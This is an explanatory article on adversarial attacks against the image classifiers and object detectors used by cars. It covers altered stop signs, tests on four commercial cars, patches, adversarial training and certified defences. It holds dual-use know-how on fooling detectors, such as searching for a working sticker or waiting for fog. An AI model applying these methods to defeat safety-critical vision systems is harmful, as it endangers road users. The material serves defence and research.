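If the direction is random for each pixel, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically changes by √10,000, or 100 units. An adversary who knows the weights can instead darken every pixel with a weight of +1 and brighten every pixel with a weight of −1. Each change then lowers the score by one unit, for a total drop of 10,000 units.

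| Pixels | Typical effect of random directions | Effect of chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the stop sign scores 1,000 units above the cut-off, random one-level changes to the pixels have a far less than one in a billion billion chance of hiding it. The adversary can hide it by changing about one pixel in ten by one level, which nobody would notice.

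Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why neural networks are vulnerable. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar example with 2,500 values per image, where a linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest harmful change.

An adversary with only partial control over how an image is changed can still cause errors with much smaller changes than random noise requires. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest change that causes an error, where d is the number of values in the image. For an image with 10,000 values, that factor is 100. It falls to about 10 if the adversary can choose any combination of just 100 random directions.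 The result also holds when the boundary between classes is curved, as long as the curvature is small.

### What the pixel example leaves out

The example assumes that the sign scores 1,000 units above the cut-off. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that an ordinary image's score also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger image is not automatically easier to attack. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Misleading either classifier on 99 per cent of the digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see.

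They also built a task in which the right half of each picture was either black or white. A linear classifier solved it perfectly, and changing its answer required turning the right half grey or closer to the opposite colour, which would change a person's answer too. A model with a linear score is therefore vulnerable to changes that people overlook only if the boundary between the classes lies close to ordinary images, in a direction that means nothing to a person.

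This objection counts against the claim that tiny changes are always enough, but chosen changes are still far more efficient than random ones at reaching the cut-off, however far away it is.

Real networks are non-linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are unusually so in the directions that an attack uses. Ordinary damage is also less random than in the example. Fog and shadow change neighbouring pixels together, so the changes may not cancel out, and they can lower a score far more than independent noise of the same size.

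### The gap in trained networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared the effects of deliberate and random changes to images on real image classifiers. For each image, they searched for a small change that altered the network's answer. Where they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large, and counted the images for which at least one random change altered the answer.

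| Test images | Altered by a chosen change (%) | Of those, by random changes up to 2× (%) | Up to 5× (%) | Up to 10× (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | not measured | not measured | 2.5 |

The traffic-sign networks only had to tell two kinds of sign apart, and they were right on 98.5 per cent of ordinary test images. A deliberately chosen change to the image could mislead them on about 770 of 1,000 such images. Random changes up to twice as large misled them on about 3 of those 770.

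An engineer who tried 2,000 random changes on one image without an error could correctly conclude, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than 0.15 per cent of such changes cause one. But a much smaller change could still cause an error every time.

The pixel example exaggerates the gap for heavy noise, though. Each traffic-sign image consists of 2,700 numbers. If the network were perfectly linear, noise up to ten times the size of the smallest harmful change should have misled it on about 0.02 per cent of the images, but Sutton and colleagues measured 36.1 per cent. Either the network's decision boundaries are far from flat, or the search missed smaller harmful changes.

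### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

Someone who manipulates a detector's input may want to hide an object, invent one or relabel one. Hiding a stop sign causes a miss, and a car may drive through the junction. Inventing a sign causes a false alarm, and the car may brake for no reason. Relabelling usually causes both errors, because the detector fails to report the real sign and reports an object of the wrong class in its place.

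Making a detector miss an object is often harder than making it report one that isn't there. Faster R-CNN misses an object only if every candidate box around it scores below the confidence threshold, but a single box scoring above the threshold is enough to produce a false detection.

A person may notice nothing unusual about a manipulated sign. Some changes are too small to see. Others are visible but look familiar. SC Magazine's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* describes alterations that pass for graffiti or street art. Drivers have learned to ignore dirt and vandalism because they can still identify a sign by its overall shape, its lettering and its position beside a junction. Convolutional networks rely more on fine detail, so a change that leaves the overall form intact can affect them much more than it affects a driver.

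Some newer driving models also read the words on signs. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that researchers misled one of these models with written commands, but only in simulation and on a miniature car.

### The first altered road signs

Early research altered image files directly, but *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that an altered real stop sign misled a classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames recorded from a moving vehicle. The experiment ran a sign classifier on recorded images and did not test how a car would react, although press coverage, including SC Magazine's, described it as fooling self-driving cars.

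A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), appeared the same year. An attack that fools a classifier does not necessarily fool a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes altered stop signs that the detector YOLOv2 failed to recognise in more than 85 per cent of frames in a laboratory video. The paper also gives preliminary results for making detectors report objects that aren't there. By 2018, researchers had demonstrated both effects on detectors, but not on the complete system inside a car.

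### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on commercial cars, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both.

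The team did not know how the cars' software worked, so they designed altered signs to work against two publicly available detectors and tested whether the signs also worked against the cars. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs from detectors, choosing ones that had already worked against models they were not built for. Three methods, two detectors and five sign-recognition functions across the four cars gave 30 combinations.

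Each car passed each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. With unaltered signs, every car was right every time.

| Method | Success reported earlier on unfamiliar models (%) | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| B | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
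| C | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6 | 2 of 30 |

Of the 30 combinations, two worked in all three runs and 28 never worked. This success rate of 6.67 per cent was about an eighth of the average in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid stop signs from the same car, but neither hid speed limit signs from it. The method with the best published results failed on every car, so success against research models poorly predicted success against products.

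Three runs per combination is very few. At 95 per cent confidence, an attack that failed all three could still succeed in up to 63 per cent of runs, and one that succeeded in all three could have a true success rate as low as 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues kept to three runs so that the sunlight would stay similar. They argue that more runs would probably not have changed the pattern, because each approach gives the car many chances to recognise the sign.

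The low speed probably favoured the cars by giving them far more time to recognise the sign than they would have on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test.

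### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was part of the explanation. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking across frames typically retains an object for less than three seconds, but these cars retained the sign until they had passed its position.

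To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work during the whole approach, because one brief detection is enough to store the sign. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability p. If the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding a sign = pᵐ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

When p = 0.5, a test that averages over frames gives both attacks a success rate of 50 per cent, but their success rates against the whole system are very different.

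| Stretches (m) | Sign stays hidden (%) | Car stores an invented sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 97 |

With five stretches, the success rate for the whole system can be about 47 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for the model. Remembering detected signs makes the car less likely to miss a real sign, but it also makes a false sign last.

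These figures are calculations, not measurements on cars. Wang and colleagues also applied the reasoning to altered stop signs they photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the estimates over several speeds and memory times.

| Method | Frames with the sign hidden, detector known (%) | Estimate for a system with memory (%) | Frames with the sign hidden, detector unknown (%) | Estimate for a system with memory (%) |
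|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| B | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| C | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

When the attacker knew the detector, method A hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored this one at close range. A version of method B that makes the detector report nonexistent signs had an estimated success rate of 87.6 per cent, almost twice the 45.1 per cent for hiding signs. The team did not test this version on the cars.

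The calculation depends heavily on the stretches being independent. An alteration that exploits a persistent weakness in a detector may work in every stretch, which would be a common-cause failure. The chance of hiding the sign would then be closer to p than to pᵐ.

In the road tests, the attacks misled only one car, which had sign memory, and the only car without sign memory resisted every attack. Memory makes hiding a sign harder in principle, but the tests do not establish that it caused the attacks' low success rate. The rate may instead have been low because the cars' detectors differed too much from the public ones.

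### Colour, size and light

A physical alteration must also remain effective after it is printed, under changing light and when captured by a camera. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical changes therefore usually have to be much larger than digital ones.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measured these limits indoors in *Breaking the Illusion*. They placed printed patches, small images designed to disrupt detection, among household objects such as a cup and a tennis racket, and ran two older YOLO detectors. They then made the same changes digitally and compared the results.

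Coloured light made the largest difference. In one scene, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with a real coloured lamp but 0.14 when the team simulated the lamp digitally. The digital test therefore greatly overstated the patch's effect. Under blue to violet light, the real patch had almost no effect. Schack and colleagues suggest that the patch's response to colour may reflect a shortage of red and violet images in COCO.

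Larger patches suppressed more detections, whether printed or digital. The printed patch stopped working when bright light caused the camera to overexpose the scene, but dimmer light hardly affected it. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness.

The patch's effect also depended on the viewing angle. A patch facing the camera lowered the confidence score for a picture of a person from 0.70 to 0.19. When the team turned the patch 60 degrees to the side, the score was about 0.6, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would detect the person again.

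These results come from tests in one indoor scene, using patches that were printed on ordinary printer paper and worked only on the detector they were made for. The results support the claim that digital tests can overstate a physical threat, but the exact figures should not be applied to road signs in daylight.

### Misuse outside research

Public sources do not appear to contain any confirmed case of someone using such a pattern on a road sign to cause harm. The AI Incident Database, a collection of AI failures and misuse, includes a report on fooled road signs, but that report describes the 2017 research. The absence of cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary miss and military uses would be less likely to become public.

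Attackers may also have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics rather than the mathematical methods that dominate research.

Incidents in Denver in 2026 fit that description. A man has repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling in front of them, trapped them with ordinary traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports more than 30 incidents. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that Waymo estimates the total cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office did not bring charges because it saw no damage, but it is collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him.

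The cones were real, and Waymo's software treats cones as marking an area that a car must not enter, so the man did not need to hide, invent or relabel anything. Even a detector with perfect adversarial robustness would have detected them, and the taxi would still have stopped.

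## Whether ordinary reliability protects against manipulation

Making a detector more reliable in noise, fog and darkness might also make it harder to mislead, but two papers from 2019 reached opposite conclusions about this for image classifiers. One argued that weakness to ordinary disturbances and weakness to deliberate manipulation come from the same errors, and the other argued that they are independent.

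### The case that they are the same errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered a classifier's error set, meaning every possible image that it gets wrong. Random noise occasionally turns a photograph into a member of this set. An attacker looks for the member closest to the photograph. If the edge of the set is flat, as in a linear classifier, then

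distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate in noise),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1 per cent).

When σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1 per cent, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself typically moves an image of 3,072 numbers by 5.54, more than 20 times as far. The same formula gives the distance for lower error rates.

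| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate in noise from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles how much an attacker has to change the image. So even if errors in noise and vulnerability to attack have the same cause, a detector could become extremely reliable in noise and still be easy to attack.

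Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For most test images, the nearest error found by an attack was about as close as the formula predicts from the error rate in noise. Training on noisy images also gave the networks some resistance to attack, and training on attacked images made them more accurate in noise and blur.

Fog and low contrast were exceptions, where both kinds of training made the networks less accurate. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7 per cent accurate, compared with 55.3 per cent for one trained on attacked images.

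### The case that they are separate

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained the same small network in several ways to sort photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one version on images with ten common changes, including noise, blur, lower contrast and rotation, and others on attacked images. The table gives the share of its ordinary accuracy each version kept.

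| Change to the test images | Ordinary training | Trained on common changes | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Lower contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten common changes | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Attack designed on a different network | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Attack designed on this network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

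Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, because training for one left the average for the other unchanged. But that average, 0.85, combines large gains on noise and blur with losses on contrast and position, much the same pattern that Ford and colleagues found. The papers' data therefore agree more than their conclusions do. The results differ mainly on whether training on ordinary damage helps against attacks. Training on noise alone gave Ford and colleagues' networks moderate protection, while training on the mixture of ten changes gave none.

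Laugros and colleagues explain the independence by citing work by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, also from 2019. According to that work, photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can destroy. An ordinary network uses these fragile patterns along with sturdier ones, and training on attacked images teaches it to do without the fragile ones. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the same idea among the explanations for why making a network resistant to attack often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, since the fragile patterns had helped it classify those images.

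*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) partly supports both views. It used an artificial task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find hard, while attacks produced obvious mistakes almost everywhere. Limiting attacks to images that could naturally occur in the task removed 90 per cent of the attack errors, and the rest resembled ordinary errors. Training with noise had a similar effect.

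If detectors behave the same way, narrowing the operating domain is a poor defence against manipulation. A carmaker can reduce ordinary errors by excluding thick fog, where they are concentrated, but an attack would also work in easy, sunny scenes, which the carmaker can't exclude.

### Detectors tested both ways

*SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the largest comparison of detectors, tested 61 of them against standard pixel attacks and 25 kinds of simulated image damage. Detectors that did well on clean COCO images also tended to do well on damaged ones, but neither score predicted performance under attack. Detectors with transformer-based feature extractors did clearly better on damaged images but only marginally better under attack.

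The lack of correlation between detectors' scores on damaged images and their scores under attack is weaker evidence than it sounds. The main comparison used each detector's score on its worst kind of damage, and almost every detector failed on a few kinds, including one type of fog and two of motion blur. Nearly all the scores were therefore close to zero, which left little variation to correlate, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions from them. It does report that its findings held when it used averages instead. Present evidence gives no reason to expect that a detector that scores well in bad weather will also score well under attack.

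Bad weather can also help an attacker. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns for hiding pedestrians from roadside cameras and found that they lowered confidence scores most when visibility was poor. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) similarly found that patches did more harm to classifiers when the image also contained noise. Someone with such a pattern could wait for fog, so testing poor conditions and attacks separately may understate the risk.

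### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a detector on images that an attack has altered. It is the most widely studied defence, and it works as follows:

1. The software takes a labelled photograph and calculates the loss, which combines errors in the class names and in the positions of the boxes.
2. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves each value slightly in that direction. It may repeat this several times, but no value may end up more than, say, 4 levels from the original on the scale from 0 to 255.
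3. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered photograph, keeping the correct labels.
4. It moves to the next photograph and designs a new attack against the network as it now stands.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that the feature extractor matters most. They started from one that had already been through adversarial training on ImageNet, whereas earlier teams had used one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The scores below are AP50 for Faster R-CNN on COCO, with attacks limited to 4 levels.

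| Training | Ordinary images | Attack on class names | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary feature extractor | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 |
| Adversarial, adversarially trained extractor | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 |
| The same, with a newer extractor (ConvNeXt-T) | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 |

When the same type of extractor was used throughout, the best method lowered the score on ordinary images by 13 points, about a fifth, and an attack could still remove half of what was left. The loss was greatest for small objects, whose COCO AP fell from 24.3 to 15.0 on ordinary images and to 5.6 under attack. A carmaker that used this method would make its cars worse at detecting distant pedestrians in everyday driving, in exchange for partial protection against an attack that may never happen.

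Computing time is less of an obstacle. Designing a thorough attack for every photograph makes training take about ten times longer, but Li, Chen and Hu got similar results in roughly the time of ordinary training by using a shortcut that reuses each calculation.

### Training against patches and clothing

An attacker in the physical world can't easily make small changes to every pixel, and is more likely to print a patch or wear a patterned coat. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to such attacks. During training, the method places a patch at a random position on about half of the labelled objects, divides it into 64 tiles, and keeps the 32 tiles where a change would increase the loss most. It also adds faint changes to the whole image.

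They tested Faster R-CNN on people, using attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector and its defence. The figures are AP50.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Patch | Rendered scenes, ordinary clothes | Patterned clothes | Camouflage-style clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which removes suspected patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
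| Training on faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The protection extended to the patterned clothes even though the training patches looked nothing like them, and it lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than a point. Those photographs are easy, though, as the score of 96.2 shows. On COCO's 80 classes, the protected detector scored only 37.8 when every object carried a small patch. The clothing results come from a computer-generated figure, and the protection varied between detectors, with a DETR-type model scoring 16.8 against the patterned clothes.

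Studies of how adversarial training affects performance in fog or blur have mainly used classifiers, which improved on blurred images but got worse on foggy ones. Fog mainly removes contrast, and both 2019 papers found the largest losses when contrast was reduced. An engineer who applies adversarial training to a car's detector should therefore repeat all the fog tests afterwards.

### Limiting how far the output can move

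Another approach limits how strongly the network can react to any small change in its input. In a network with Lipschitz constant L, a change of size d to the input can change the output by at most L × d. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt most layers of the older detector SSD so that they amplify changes as little as possible. The arrows in the table run from the standard SSD to the rebuilt one, and the scores are mAP50.

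| Images | Ordinary | Attack on class names |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC, 20 classes) | 78.7 → 56.6 | 1.8 → 16.6 |
| Driving (KITTI, 3 classes) | 79.8 → 76.8 | 22.9 → 65.3 |
| Runways from the air (LARD, 1 class) | 95.1 → 94.8 | 2.6 → 22.4 |

Ordinary accuracy fell sharply with 20 classes but only slightly on the driving and runway images, which is encouraging for systems that look for only a few kinds of object. Training took about twice as long, but the finished detector runs no slower.

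The attacks were very small, however. On the driving and runway images, the permitted change, if spread evenly, would alter each pixel value by about a seventh of one brightness level. The attacks still cut the standard detector's score on runways from 95.1 to 2.6, and the rebuilt detector lost three-quarters of its score.

The trade-off may also depend on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compared standard adversarial training with a new variant in place recognition, where a network identifies the location shown in a photograph. On one model, the variant raised accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4.6 points. The standard method eventually did better under attack, but by then its accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by more than 14 points.

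### Certified defences against patches

The defences discussed so far are all empirical, meaning they have held up against the attacks people have tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within stated limits can succeed on a particular image. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, built the first certified defence against patches after finding that simple attacks broke most existing defences.

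Many certified defences work by masking. Suppose an image measures 600 by 600 pixels and a patch may be up to 100 by 100. The software makes 25 copies of the image and blanks out a different 200-by-200 square in each, with the squares starting 100 pixels apart. Wherever the patch is, at least one square covers it completely, so the detector's output for that copy is the same as it would be without the patch. If the detector finds a stop sign in all 25 masked copies of the image without a patch, and the system keeps any box that a copy produces, then no patch up to that size can hide the sign.

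The example also shows the main weaknesses. If the sign is only 80 pixels wide, some of the squares cover it entirely, so the proof fails for a patch stuck on the sign, where an attacker would probably put one. Larger patches need larger squares, which hide more of the scene. Keeping every box from every copy lets through more false alarms, and the proof doesn't rule out an attacker making the detector report a sign that isn't there.

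The RF-DETR model that takes 17.2 milliseconds per image would take 0.43 seconds to process 25 copies one after another. A car at 50 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. Median smoothing, a different technique, certifies both boxes and classes against faint changes to the whole image, but Lébé and colleagues note that it needs 2,000 runs per detection, which would take 34 seconds on the same model.

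Certified methods of defending against patches can cause only a small loss of ordinary accuracy. *DetectorGuard* (2021) works alongside any existing detector and gives a proof of robustness against patches meant to hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a later paper on masking, reports a loss of about 1 per cent on clean images. But *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) lists among the main limits of certified methods that the size and number of patches must be fixed in advance. A proof for one patch of a given size does not cover two patches or a slightly larger one.

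A weaker guarantee is only that the system will raise an alarm whenever a patch causes an error. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that earlier methods of this kind could not certify images that the model already got wrong, or whose masked copies received different labels. Their method extends the guarantee to some of those images. Ordinary reliability does help here, since a model that recognises a half-hidden sign is more likely to give the masked copies the same label, which makes the image easier to certify.

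### What a threat model adds

A threat model states what an attacker is trying to do, what they know and what they can change. It does for attacks what the operating domain does for weather, and without one a claim that a detector is "robust" can't be tested. For an altered stop sign it might read:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Make passing cars miss the sign |
| Knowledge | Owns a car of the same model, but has no access to its software |
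| Permitted change | One sticker, up to 20 centimetres wide |
| Attempts | A week of trials on a private road |

The size and number of an attack's steps often decide the result. A defence called AARD had a published AP50 of 41.5 under attack. Li, Chen and Hu attacked it with the same limit of 8 levels per pixel, but used several small steps instead of large ones, and the score fell to 0.7. The same detector with no defence scored 1.3.

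What the attacker knows about the system matters as much. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two printed bars were stuck on a real speed limit sign, which was then photographed from up to 4.6 metres away. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with the new defence did so in 12 of 16. The bars had been designed against other models, so the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or adapt to it. The paper leaves attackers who do to later work.

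### Why an accident rate says little about attacks

An accident rate reflects conditions that arise independently of the detector. Fog, for example, does not get thicker because a detector has worked in it. Becker and colleagues left attacks out of their catalogue of image damage because attacks are so different in nature and aims.

Suppose a randomly chosen sticker hides a stop sign from a certain detector once in 10,000 times. If stickers appear on signs by chance, the carmaker can reasonably ignore them. But someone with a copy of the detector can try 30,000 stickers on a computer, and the chance that at least one works is

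1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95.

At 17.2 milliseconds each, the search takes under nine minutes. A search guided by the network's own calculations would need far fewer tries.

The attacker can then reuse the sticker. If 1,000 cars with this detector pass a sign each day, chance stickers would cause about one miss every ten days. A chosen sticker that works on half of the approaches would cause 500 misses a day at one junction, and the attacker could put copies at others. This is a deliberate common-cause failure, and adding more cars with the same detector would cause more misses.

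An exact copy of a detector is hard to obtain, and the failure of most of Wang and colleagues' attacks on commercial cars suggests that this gives real protection. The protection is weaker when detectors share parts. Li, Chen and Hu found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same feature extractor than between those with different ones. Many products start from the same few public extractors, so an attacker may not need the carmaker's own software.

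### Which problem deserves the effort

The case for putting natural failures first is that cars have hit people in the dark and in glare, while no public source confirms a crash caused by an adversarial pattern. Ford and colleagues argue that a model that fails in ordinary noise is not secure either, because an attacker can use the noise. They add that errors in noise are much easier to measure than errors under the worst possible change to an image. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy under ordinary conditions, which affects everyone.

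The opposing argument is that the record reflects a lack of motive more than the difficulty of an attack. A vandal gains little by hiding a stop sign from a few cars, and could take the sign down instead. The man in Denver needed only cones. The motive could change quickly if someone saw a way to profit from attacks, for example by threatening a taxi company's whole fleet, and a carmaker can't retrain and recheck a detector overnight.

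For driver assistance and driverless taxis today, the first argument seems stronger. The known harm is large, and the tests on commercial cars suggest that the difficulty of attacks, as well as a lack of motive, has kept attackers away. The argument is weaker for detectors meant to find people who don't want to be found. Someone carrying a gun past a school's cameras, or a burglar in front of a security camera, already has a reason to defeat the detector, so attack tests belong in the first round of testing for these systems.

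A better trial on cars would help to settle the dispute. Wang and colleagues used ready-made attacks at 5 mph. A skilled team could instead spend several weeks adapting its patterns to one current model at road speed, and publish the hours and money it took. Success with little time and money would mean that attackers have lacked only a motive, while repeated failure would suggest that the attacks are hard to carry out.

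Crash investigators would also have to keep the camera images and inspect the signs, since a successful attack can look like an ordinary miss.
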